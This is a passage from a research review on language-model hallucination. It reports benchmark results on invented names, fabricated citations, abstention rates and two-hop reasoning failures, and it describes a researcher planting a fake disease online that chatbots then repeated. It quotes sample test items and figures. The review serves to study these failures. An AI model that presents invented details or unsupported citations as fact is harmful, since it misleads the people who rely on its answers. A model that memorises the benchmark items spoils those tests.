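where r is the ratio of the two frequencies, and α and r₀ are constants. Each tenfold increase in the ratio therefore adds the same amount to R. Overshadowing also increased when the distinctive part was a smaller share of the wording, and in larger models. Models that the researchers fine-tuned on invented facts followed the same pattern.

A famous person is likely to have a few facts that appear in texts thousands of times and many that appear rarely, so the ratios can be large. A model asked for Angela Merkel's doctoral supervisor might name her husband, Joachim Sauer, who is also a chemist and is mentioned with her far more often than her supervisor is. But r compares two facts, so an obscure person known for one thing could have an equally high ratio. The law supports the claim that strong associations displace weaker ones, but it doesn't show that fame itself causes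 the errors. Because all the training sentences were true, it does show that a model can make this kind of error without learning from false text.

The rarer information can remain in the model. Zhang and colleagues built a text-generation method that gives more weight to words the model has underweighted. It improved factual accuracy by 27.9 per cent on their own test set without further training.

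### Errors despite a stored fact

Recent models may have stored many of the facts they fail to supply. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if a model could usually supply it in response to at least one of two prompts that reproduced the original passage up to where the fact appeared. They counted it as *known* only if the model usually answered all four ordinary questions about it correctly. Two questions asked for the object, and two reversed questions asked for the subject.

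GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning before they answered. Models encoded popular facts only slightly more often than rare ones, with a gap of a few percentage points for the leading models, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall without it.

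The definitions maximise this contrast, since one success is enough for encoding and one failure rules out knowledge. A passage of around a hundred words may also help a model guess. Still, a signal that perfectly detected whether GPT-5 stores a fact would mark nearly all of these facts as known, including most of those the model fails to recall. To predict success, the signal would have to reflect how easily the model can recall the fact from the question.

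Models can also make these errors with confidence. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examines wrong answers that models give with high certainty even though they know the right one. With one prompt wording, about 20 per cent of Mistral's wrong answers had a probability above the certainty threshold. The figure covers errors of this type on any subject, famous or not.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how models handle competing associations. They wrote biographies that broadly fit two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions, models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families chose the wrong scientist between 2.5 and 37.2 per cent of the time when the two names were the only options. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

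Hu and colleagues explain the errors by how often each association occurs in training. Their mathematical model assumes that the wording of the prompt doesn't change the language model's preference between the two scientists, so the more frequent association wins almost by definition. The experimental result doesn't depend on this assumption, but the language models were forced to choose, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have declined if they could.

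### Real papers with invented contents

Similarly, a model can recall a paper's title but not its findings. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models in conversations that require a citation for each factual claim. Half of its research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. Without web search, GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave a faulty reference for 28.1 per cent of the claims checked, and Claude Opus 4.5 for 38.6 per cent. Much more often, the cited source did not support the claim. This happened in 73.8 per cent of cases for GPT-5.2 and 83.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

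The difference between these rates means that, for both models, at least 45 per cent of claims had a sound reference that did not support them. The researchers suggest that titles appear widely on the web, while detailed findings appear mostly in the full papers. A model would then recognise many papers whose contents it can't recall. The instruction to cite sources probably led to more unsupported claims by discouraging the models from leaving a claim out. The results do not distinguish famous scholars from obscure ones.

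In a separate test with short questions, models guessed more often about real but little-known artworks and papers than about made-up ones. Even slight familiarity may lead a model to attempt an answer.

### Whether models decline less when the subject is famous

Models know more about famous subjects, so they have fewer chances to be wrong about them. To find out whether they are also worse at noticing what they lack, we need to look only at the questions they fail to answer correctly:

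abstention per miss = declined / (declined + wrong)

If models judge by familiarity, this rate should fall as subjects become more famous, even if the number of wrong answers per question falls too.

The two rates can differ greatly. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8 per cent of entities correctly. Llama described about 30 per cent incorrectly, and Gemma about 59 per cent. Of the entities it did not describe correctly, Llama declined to answer about half, and Gemma only 4 per cent. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives figures for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, that show equally large differences among models from 2024. The last column is calculated from the other three.

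| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Abstention per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 49% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 79% |

Claude 3 Haiku gave the fewest correct answers, but it also gave the fewest wrong ones because it declined so often. Among these three Claude models, those with more correct answers declined a smaller share of the questions they failed to answer correctly. That would fit the familiarity explanation, since a model that has learned more will recognise more subjects, but differences in training could produce the same pattern.

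*HalluLens* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of fame. It draws 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages, grouped into ten bands by how few links it takes to reach them from other pages. Llama and Claude models declined to answer more often when the questions came from the most obscure pages. Overall, around 27 per cent of the answers Llama 3.1 405B attempted were wrong, and this share stayed fairly constant across the bands. The model answered a larger share of the questions about better-known pages correctly, so it must have attempted more of them.

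The model must therefore have declined a smaller share of the questions it missed, where misses include both declined questions and wrong answers. Suppose it attempts 30 of 100 questions about obscure pages and gets 27 per cent of those wrong. It declines 70 and gives about 8 wrong answers, so it abstains on 90 per cent of its misses. If it attempts 60 of 100 questions about well-known pages with the same error rate, it declines 40 and gives about 16 wrong answers, so the share drops to 71 per cent. In this example, the model misses fewer questions about well-known pages (about 56, compared with 78) but gives twice as many wrong answers.

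Cheang and colleagues' results allow a similar estimate. If their refusal-trained Llama declined 82 per cent of unassociated errors and 28 per cent of associated ones at every level of popularity, it would decline about 81 per cent of all errors in the least popular band and 66 per cent in the most popular. The true gap could be larger, because the model might also decline fewer unassociated errors when the subject is famous.

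Gemma-4-12B's refusal rates allow a comparison without any such assumption about kinds of error. Before Brzezinka steered it, the model declined to describe 24 per cent of the well-known athletes and 81 per cent of the obscure ones. It therefore declined at least 81 per cent of the obscure athletes it did not describe correctly. To match that rate on the 42 well-known athletes, it would have had to describe about 30 correctly. Neither Gemma-4 model described more than 7 correctly in Brzezinka's earlier study, and more lenient marking is unlikely to close so large a gap.

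The comparisons above suggest that models decline a smaller share of the questions they miss when the subject is better known. One weakness is that these comparisons all count a refusal as a miss, even if the model could have answered correctly. Such refusals are probably more common for famous subjects, because models know more about them, so correcting for this would tend to widen the difference. A more serious limitation is that the questions about famous subjects differ from those about obscure ones. None of these studies tests a model on several facts about the same famous person, makes it answer the questions it declined, and then compares its refusals with its failures.

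The details models include about a subject give less support for a large effect of fame. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compares models' statements about entities in three popularity bands of 200 entities each. DeepSeek V3.2 was correct in 37 per cent of its statements about the least popular entities and 48 per cent of those about the most popular. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 46 and 43 per cent. A model that could tell which details it didn't know would leave them out, so most of its statements would be correct at every level of popularity. These models instead included many false details about both prominent and obscure entities.

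### Details that models do decline

Models sometimes decline questions about well-known subjects. For questions that need an answer of at least a paragraph, *HalluLens* uses only the five better-known bands of Wikipedia pages. Llama 3.1 70B declined 13.5 per cent of these questions, Llama 3.1 405B 8.9 per cent and Claude 3 Sonnet 6.9 per cent, while GPT-4o declined almost none. More recent models can be more cautious. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of all questions, though these results do not separate famous entities from obscure ones.

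These refusals count against the subject version of the familiarity explanation only if the model recognises the subject well and declines because it lacks the particular fact. A subject can have one of the better-known Wikipedia pages without the model recognising it strongly, and a model may decline for other reasons, such as caution about personal details. Most of Gemma-4's refusals about well-known athletes involved the least familiar names, as expected if the model judges by familiarity.

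## Invented names that look real

Before researchers can test a model on a famous person, they have to find out which details the model doesn't know. They can skip this step with an invented person. A footballer who never existed has no club, so any club the model names is an error. Researchers can mark thousands of replies this way without a list of correct answers, because they only have to check whether each reply treats the name as real.

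A model that passes this test could be judging by either familiarity or retrievability, since both would lead it to answer "I don't know". Errors are more informative. A model that describes an invented subject may have failed to detect that the name is unknown, perhaps because parts of it are familiar, or it may have detected this and answered anyway.

### Making the names

One way to make a name look real is to recombine parts of real ones. *HalluLens* has two tests of invented names. The first swaps words between the names of animals, plants and bacteria in a taxonomic database, and between the names of medicines in a list of 250,000. One result is *Penapis lusitanica*, supposedly an animal. The second uses businesses, events and products made up by language models, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Models often recognise their own inventions as fictional, so two models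 propose names and a third combines them.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 60,000 invented terms and entities by recombining parts of real ones. For terms, they joined pieces of existing words and replaced part of a real term with the result. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". For entities, such as events and creative works, they attached a common pattern like "Battle for" to a rarer phrase from the same category, which produced "Battle for Wagner".

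Brzezinka also controlled for length in the graded study of Polish names. The invented names followed Polish word formation, and Brzezinka selected them so that token counts could barely distinguish them from real names. The AUROC for token count was 0.49 to 0.52 across the four model families.

Researchers then have to check that nothing real already has the invented name. *HalluLens* compared the recombined names with the source databases and searched the web for the model-written ones. Jung and Gonen searched for each name in four capitalization patterns in Dolma, a text collection of 2.3 trillion tokens, and kept only names with no exact match.

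These checks can't prove that something doesn't exist, and Dolma's text ends in 2023. A phrase that appears nowhere can also make sense. "Levamisole dermatitis", one of the invented terms, combines the name of a real drug with a real term for skin inflammation. A model that explains it as a skin reaction to the drug has interpreted it reasonably, but the reply would count as an error unless the model made clear that it was guessing.

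### Results from HalluLens

*HalluLens* asked 13 models from 2024 to describe the invented subjects. Another model judged whether each reply treated the subject as real, and agreed with human judges about 95 per cent of the time. The table shows eight of the 13 models. Its last column gives the share of short questions drawn from Wikipedia that each model refused to answer.

| Model | Accepted recombined species and medicines | Accepted model-written names | Refused real questions |
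|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7% | 7.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.1% | 11.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 90.9% | 76.1% | 1.1% |

All 13 models accepted recombined names more often than model-written ones, possibly because the recombined names have familiar parts. "Lusitanica" suggests Portugal, for example, so a model can write something plausible about *Penapis lusitanica* without having seen the name before. But the two tests cover different topics, and models may just accept an unknown plant more readily than an unknown shop.

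Models that refused more real questions (last column) also tended to accept fewer invented names. Across all 13 models, these two tendencies had a rank correlation of 0.82, with acceptance averaged over the two tests. Some refusals of real questions were sensible, since the models would have got many of them wrong. Still, a low rate of accepting invented names may mean only that a model refuses a lot. Gemma 2 models, for instance, refused questions about invented medicines because they refused questions about medicines in general.

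A Claude model described the invented name *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that it could say nothing more with confidence. Acceptance rates don't distinguish this reply from a detailed false description.

### Noticing a name is unknown and answering anyway

Jung and Gonen varied the question as well as the name. They asked six open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, whether an invented thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. They counted any reply in which the model did not abstain as an error. Averaged over all the questions, the error rate ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. The models made errors 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether the thing exists, but 33.4 per cent when asked what it means.

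We can use this gap to estimate how often a model invents a meaning for something it would not say exists. Let E be the share of names that the models treat as real when asked directly, and M the share for which they invent a meaning. Even if the models invented a meaning for every name in E, there would still be names that they described but did not accept as real when asked:

described but not accepted as real ≥ M − E

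From the averages above, this share is at least 33.4 − 16.2 = 17.2 per cent of names, or about half of those for which the models invented a meaning. The next table gives the error rates on smaller sets of about 1,000 terms and 1,000 entities, which Jung and Gonen used to test additional models.

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Entities: does it exist? | Entities: what does it mean? |
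|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 48% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 5% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% | 22% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 29% | 29% |

The gap is clearest in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which seldom answered that invented terms exist but defined more than half of them. When Jung and Gonen raised its reasoning level from low to medium, the share it defined fell to 41 per cent. These figures exclude replies in which the model ran out of space before it finished reasoning.

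Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar gap for terms but none for entities. It accepted 29 per cent of invented entities even when asked directly whether they existed, so all its errors on entities could come from failing to detect that the names are unknown. Some of these names may also be too ordinary to reject. Two human raters found the invented entities as plausible as rare real ones but less specific. They found no reliable difference for terms.

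The gap doesn't prove that a model registers the name as unknown while inventing a meaning for it. Unlike "What does this mean?", the question "Does this exist?" suggests that the answer could be no, and a model might give that answer for any odd phrase. The three models in Brzezinka's study that never refused are better evidence, because they described invented people and places even though their activations distinguished invented names from real ones.

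### Different answers about the same invented name

Models' error rates also varied with the kind of fact requested. Llama 3.1 8B invented a meaning for 26 per cent of the terms but gave a date for fewer than 1 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B with low reasoning invented a meaning for 55 per cent and a place for 73 per cent. Jung and Gonen suggest that models are more willing to answer questions that allow a wide range of answers, such as what a term means or what it is used for. GPT-OSS-20B's high rate for places doesn't fit that pattern.

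These differences can't come from stored facts about the terms, because the terms are invented. This matters for experiments that hold a subject fixed and vary the relation. If a model answers a question about Merkel's mother tongue but declines one about her supervisor, its response may depend on which fact it has stored, or it may treat the two kinds of question differently for everyone. Asking the same questions about invented people would help distinguish these explanations.

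### Invented, rare and common concepts

Jung and Gonen also compared invented names with real concepts, both common ones with at least 500 matches in Dolma and rare ones with no more than 15. The three models that abstained most on invented names (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B) also tended to abstain more on common concepts. Part of their success therefore came from abstaining more often in general, as in *HalluLens*.

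Across 64 combinations of model, question type and name type, abstention on invented names correlated more strongly with abstention on rare concepts (0.755) than with abstention on common ones (0.322). Jung and Gonen conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones when researchers study how models behave near the limits of their knowledge. The familiarity explanation also predicts a resemblance, since a model has little reason to recognise either kind of name.

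But the correlation could be high even if models abstained much more often on invented names than on rare ones. In the *HalluHard* results described earlier, models guessed more often about real but little-known artworks and papers than about invented ones. Tests with invented names could therefore underestimate how often models make up details about obscure real subjects.

The models also gave different reasons for abstaining when the concepts were common. They were more likely to accept that the concept exists and decline only the detail requested, for example because the concept has no particular place of origin. The subject version of the familiarity explanation can't account for these replies, because the models recognised the subject and still declined. The association version can, because a model could decline when it finds no link between a concept and a place, without checking for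 an answer.

A model can abstain and still make something up. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 replies in which models had abstained on invented names, and 11 of them included false information about something related.

### Size and specialist training

Larger models did not consistently make fewer errors. In the Qwen3 family, error rates generally fell up to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave a meaning for 51 per cent of invented terms, almost twice the rate of the 8-billion-parameter version. But in *HalluLens*, the largest Llama model had the lowest acceptance rates of all. More word parts may be familiar to larger models, but these models also differ in how their developers trained them to refuse.

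Specialist training had mixed effects too. SaulLM 7B, a legal model built on Mistral 7B, made errors on 90 per cent of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64 per cent for the original model. Exposure to legal writing might make any legal-sounding phrase look more familiar. But Google's MedGemma 4B, a medical model, did better than the general Gemma 3 4B, with errors on 47 per cent of questions about invented medical terms compared with 90 per cent. BioMistral 7B, another medical model, did worse than its general counterpart, with errors on 76 per cent compared with 67 per cent.

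### Whether spelling gives the names away

A model might reject an invented name because its spelling is unusual, without detecting whether the name appeared in its training data. Brzezinka trained simple classifiers on the names alone to test how well spelling distinguishes real names from invented ones. A classifier that used short sequences of letters reached an AUROC of 0.786, so it ranked a random real name above a random invented one almost four times out of five. Length and token counts, each used alone, reached at most 0.61.

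The probes on models' activations scored 0.86 to 0.93, which is 0.07 to 0.15 higher than the letter classifier. The lead is smallest in Qwen3-14B, where the 95 per cent confidence interval for the probe's score starts at 0.81. Brzezinka concludes that spelling doesn't fully explain the probes' success. That is reasonable, but the letter classifier's 0.786 is not the highest score possible from spelling alone. The dataset has only 1,440 names, while a language model has seen far more and could judge much better which combinations of letters, or of first names and surnames, are usual. Brzezinka acknowledges that the study did not control for how common the parts of each name are.

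Real names too recent for a model to have seen are a better control, because nobody designed them to look real. Ferrando and colleagues tested new song titles and found that the feature for unknown names was active on more than half of them, so something other than odd invented spellings can activate it.

### Familiar fiction and unfamiliar inventions

Another way to control for spelling is to compare invented names with names from well-known fiction. Bikini Bottom, the undersea home of SpongeBob SquarePants, doesn't exist, but a model's training data probably contains a lot about it. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) used statements about such fictional things and about newly invented ones. One set of invented statements had roughly the same letter-pair frequencies as the fictional statements, and another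 set was matched to real statements in the same way.

They put 100 of these statements before a true statement, such as one about the location of a real city, and asked 21 open models whether the true statement was true, false or neither. They then measured how many true statements each model stopped accepting:

retraction rate = accepted before but not after / accepted before

For statements about cities, the median retraction rate was 0.27 after fictional statements and 0.53 after the invented statements with matching letter pairs. For definitions of words, the rates were 0.34 and 0.67. The letter pairs were similar, so they are unlikely to explain these differences. The pattern was weaker for medical statements.

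The experiment measures how firmly models hold true beliefs, not whether they recognise that they know nothing about an invented place. A model that has just read 100 statements about places like Norminsk might also choose "neither" more readily. That would count as a retraction even if the model hadn't changed its view of the real city. When Dies and colleagues made an equivalent change to the labels used to train a probe, the median retraction rate stayed below 0.08. The results do show that models respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar names of nonexistent things, so familiarity can't be the same as a judgment that something is real.

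### Asking models how much they know about invented bacteria

Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, asked models directly whether they knew about a bacterium. They invented 200 names, 50 from each of four recipes. The first recipe, which produced the least realistic names, joined two English words ("Blue Apple"), and the second joined two Latin words ("Corpus magnum"). The third added an invented species name to a real genus (*Escherichia phantasmus*), and the fourth added a real species name to an invented genus (*Pseudobacterium coli*).

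The researchers asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each supposed species as limited, moderate or extensive. Two of the three versions of the question also let the model say that it had no information. The most advanced models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge in no more than 0.5 per cent of their replies, and the weakest in about 65 per cent. If "limited" also counts as an error, the range becomes roughly 0.5 to 92 per cent. That stricter count is hard to interpret because one version of the question offered no answer more modest than "limited".

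The best models were therefore very good at saying that they knew little about an invented species. The question is closer to "Does this exist?" than to "What does this mean?", since it directs the model to consider its own knowledge. The results don't show what the same models would write if a user asked for a description. The ranges also combine all four recipes, so they don't show whether a familiar genus such as *Escherichia* makes a false claim more likely.

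### Newer models and nonsense questions

Some newer models challenge nonsensical questions much more often. The model-evaluation organisation Arena describes BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 questions based on nonsense in software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial pushback or acceptance. Among more than 80 models, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 series did far better than other companies' models.

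According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. By the end of that year, Claude models pushed back more than 70 per cent of the time. In May 2026, petergpt, who developed *BullshitBench v2*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chat model clearly challenged 34 of the benchmark's 100 questions and partly challenged another 39.

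These questions test many kinds of false premises. Some use only real terms, so a model could recognise every word and still need to object. The improvement suggests that developers can train models to question a user's assumptions, but it doesn't show that the models have become better at detecting unfamiliar names.

### Search tools and planted information

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which changes what a test with invented names measures. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helped commercial chatbots abstain, probably because nothing matched the name. A chatbot can then decline even if the underlying model can't tell whether it knows the answer. This works less well for rare real subjects, because a search may return a few results that the model misunderstands. Some users also can't allow searches for privacy or security reasons.

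Search can also lead a model to accept an invented name if someone has put it online. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and planted it in blog posts and preprints (papers posted without peer review). She explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that when she described red eyelids and long hours at a screen, chatbots ruled out more common conditions and then suggested bixonimania. Although one preprint stated that the whole paper was made up, a peer-reviewed journal still cited the condition as real.

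Her account doesn't give error rates for particular models or show whether they got the name from training or from live search. Either way, the planted text changed the test by giving bixonimania, a made-up disease, documented symptoms that a chatbot could retrieve and repeat accurately.

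## Questions that combine familiar names

A model can know every fact a question requires and still get it wrong. For example, some small language models know that *Hamlet* is set in Denmark and that the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen, but reply "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Researchers call this a *two-hop* question because it takes two facts to answer, and call Denmark the *bridge entity* because it links them.

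Questions that combine familiar names separate familiarity from retrievability without relying on obscure facts. A model would predict that it can answer all three questions if it judged by how familiar Hamlet and Denmark are, but only the two about a single name if it judged by whether it could retrieve the answers.

Questions about events that never happened can do the same. Suppose someone asks in which city Abraham Lincoln met Marie Curie. A model will recognise both names, but the two never met, because Lincoln died in 1865 and Curie was born in 1867. The model may know both dates and still not compare them. Even if it declines to answer, that doesn't prove it compared them. Few documents mention Lincoln and Curie together, so a model that judged by how strongly it connects the names would also decline. A stricter test would ask about a false event involving names that often appear together.

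### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues named this kind of failure the *compositionality gap* in 2023. It is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong, among those for which it knows both parts:

gap = P(combined answer wrong | both single answers right)

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work found the gap in models with up to 175 billion parameters. The Hamlet example comes from *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which tested three models with one to two billion parameters on 20 pairs of well-known facts. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 40 single questions correctly but only 12 of the 20 combined ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. The other two models did about as well. Their typical mistake was to give the bridge entity as the answer.

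Much larger models have the same problem when they answer without reasoning first. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, built questions from Wikidata facts about popular entities, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. They used a question only if the model could answer each of its parts separately. Large models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of the questions that combined two facts, but at most 12 per cent of those that combined four or more.

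Detkov and colleagues also put the facts in the prompt and replaced every real name with an invented one. The same models then answered all the two-hop questions correctly, even though the prompt included 16 irrelevant chains of facts. They did much better with the invented names than with famous ones, so a model judging only by familiarity would be more confident in the condition where it did worse. The researchers did not measure confidence. The comparison also doesn't show that familiar names do any harm, because the facts were in the prompt only when the names were invented.

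Some of the correct answers from memory may not involve combining facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give an example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*: a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could answer "United States" because that country often appears near her name. To prevent this, they excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Detkov and colleagues removed chains with direct links in Wikidata, which is a weaker safeguard because two names can appear together in many texts without such a link.

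### Single facts without combinations

Karmim and colleagues avoided these shortcuts by controlling all of their models' training text. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six facts, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. For one group, some versions of the training text also contained combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. They then trained the models on questions about three-quarters of this group and tested them on the remaining quarter and on people who had never appeared in a combined fact.

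The models recalled up to 97 per cent of the single facts about these held-out people, but answered only 1 or 2 per cent of the two-hop questions about them. Some of the training formats weakened recall of single facts, which makes the comparison less clear. One version of a model with a Llama-style design did not have this problem. It recalled 99 per cent of the single facts about held-out people and answered 1 per cent of the two-hop questions. For the other group, it answered 77 per cent of the two-hop questions it had not been trained on.

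A model that judged by the name alone would be as confident about the birthday of a held-out person's friend as about the held-out person's own birthday, and it would almost always get the friend's wrong. But the researchers tested these small models only for accuracy, so it is unknown how the models would have judged their own knowledge.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must be trained on combined facts about people before it can combine facts about them. This may be too strong for larger models, which have already been trained on a great deal of text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on invented facts, failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

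### Why knowing both facts is not enough

The order in which a network processes a question partly explains this. As described earlier, early layers collect information about a name and later ones extract the answer. In a two-hop question, the network has to find the bridge entity first, and only the remaining layers can then look up a fact about it.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in an eight-layer network trained on artificial symbols. They taught it every fact individually but used only some of the facts in combined examples. The network learned to answer new combinations if the second fact had appeared in the combined examples, but failed if that fact had been taught only by itself, no matter how long the training lasted.

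When the question is about the capital of Denmark, the lower layers find "Copenhagen" and the upper layers only have to output it. When the question is about the capital of Hamlet's country, the lower layers find "Denmark" and the upper layers have to look up its capital, which training on single facts never taught them to do. For single facts, a simple linear formula predicted the final activations almost perfectly from those at layer 5, as we would expect if the upper layers were only passing an answer along. The formula worked much less well for combined questions. Training the upper layers to look up facts from intermediate activations greatly improved performance on the combinations that had failed.

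Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found a related limit in full-sized models. Shi took the activations a model produces when it reads the name of the correct bridge entity and inserted them into a two-hop question at different layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, this helped at layers 2 to 10 of 28 but not at late layers, so a model that identifies Denmark only in its late layers does so too late to look up the capital. At the best layers, the insertion raised accuracy across the tested models from 3–6 per cent to 20–26 per cent, close to the 22–34 per cent they reached when the question named the entity.

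Shi also fine-tuned models on changed facts, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models stated the new fact correctly at least 97 per cent of the time, but correctly answered only about 30 per cent of questions that also required a fact about the new entity, such as who Japan's head of state is. With their original knowledge, they had correctly answered 51 to 55 per cent of the corresponding questions. Inserting the correct entity's activations into the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 roughly doubled its accuracy, so it still had many of the facts needed for the second step. A different training method, which made the activations for "her country of citizenship" resemble those for "Japan", raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 30 to 71 per cent without training on any combined questions.

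In 25 to 56 per cent of the errors after ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered with the bridge entity, like the small models that said "Denmark". On Koriat's account, people judge whether they know an answer by how readily something comes up. A model that judged the same way could be overconfident about two-hop questions because something relevant comes up that isn't the answer, even if the familiarity of the names had no effect on it.

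### Confidence as the number of steps grows

The accuracy results show where a judgment based on familiarity would be wrong, but not whether models make that mistake. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*. They gave 11 models 1,186 chemistry questions that each required one to four facts. The models could search a collection of documents up to five times and had to decide when to stop and answer.

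On questions they had failed to answer from memory, several models became more overconfident as the number of facts increased. The problem was largest in GPT-5 and also appeared in DeepSeek R1, GLM 4.6 and Grok 4 Fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rarely overconfident at any number of steps. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large more often made the opposite mistake of continuing to search after they had enough evidence.

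Here, a model counts as "overconfident" if it ran fewer searches than the question had steps and stopped without enough evidence. Evidence was measured by how much of the required information the searches had found and how well that information supported the model's partial answers. The researchers did not ask the models how confident they were. Some of the increase follows from this definition. Every model had to search at least once, so none could be overconfident on a one-step question, and a model that always stopped after two searches could be overconfident only on questions with three or four steps.

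The label had some connection to errors, as models were right 61.5 per cent of the time when they stopped too early and 74.2 per cent when they stopped appropriately. But the questions used specialised chemical names that changed from one question to the next. The study shows that some models stop searching too soon on longer questions, and this could have many causes besides familiar names.

### An experiment that would settle it

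None of these studies compares a model's confidence on single and combined questions about the same names, and apparently no other published experiment does. An experiment could use sets of three questions, such as "Where does *Hamlet* take place?", "What is the capital of Denmark?" and "What is the capital of Hamlet's country?" Researchers would keep only sets in which the model answers both single questions correctly. Before each question, they would ask the model whether it can answer and record the score J used by Fu and colleagues. The model would then answer immediately, without written reasoning.

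The first and third questions both name only Hamlet, so a difference in J between them could not come from the name. But a lower J for the third question would not be enough to show self-knowledge, because the model might have learned that nested questions are hard and lowered its confidence for all of them. The better comparison is between combined questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

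| What the judgment depends on | Single and combined questions | Combined questions, right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity of the name | Same confidence | Same confidence |
| Form of the question | Lower for combined questions | Same confidence |
| Access to the answer | Lower when the combined answer is missing | Higher for right answers |

The right and wrong groups would need the same mix of relations, since capitals may be easier than birth years. The first name and the final answer ("Hamlet" and "Copenhagen") would also need to appear together about as often in both groups, since co-occurrence is related to both accuracy and confidence. Detkov and colleagues' two-hop questions would be a good starting point, because their models got roughly half of them right, which would provide plenty of examples for each group.

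### False links between real people and events

*MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) gives more direct evidence about whether models decline questions that have no answer. Its 700 questions falsely link real people, places and events. One asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the 125-kilogram freestyle class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. Nemati first carried Iran's flag at the 2016 Olympics in Rio de Janeiro, where no Iranian won that class. Hassan Yazdani, one of the possible answers, won freestyle gold there in the 74-kilogram class.

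This is a harder test than the question about Lincoln and Curie, because Iran, wrestling and the 2016 Olympics are in fact connected. A model that judged by the strength of these associations would answer. To decline for the right reason, it would have to identify which Olympics the question refers to and determine that the gold medal it recalls was won in a different weight class.

Each question had three plausible answers and the option "I do not know", which was always correct. In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 46 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.0 Pro 29 per cent and GPT-4o 23 per cent. Three smaller open models chose it between 5 and 19 per cent of the time. Four of the six models therefore chose it less often than the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

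Shafiei and colleagues then asked the models that had declined to answer whether the reason was missing knowledge or false information in the question. Claude chose false information 23 per cent of the time and Gemini 26 per cent. If these are shares of the "I do not know" replies, as seems likely, Claude identified the false premise in only about 11 per cent of all questions. It would then have attributed most of its refusals to missing knowledge, though "I do not know" is still a sensible reply to a question with no answer.

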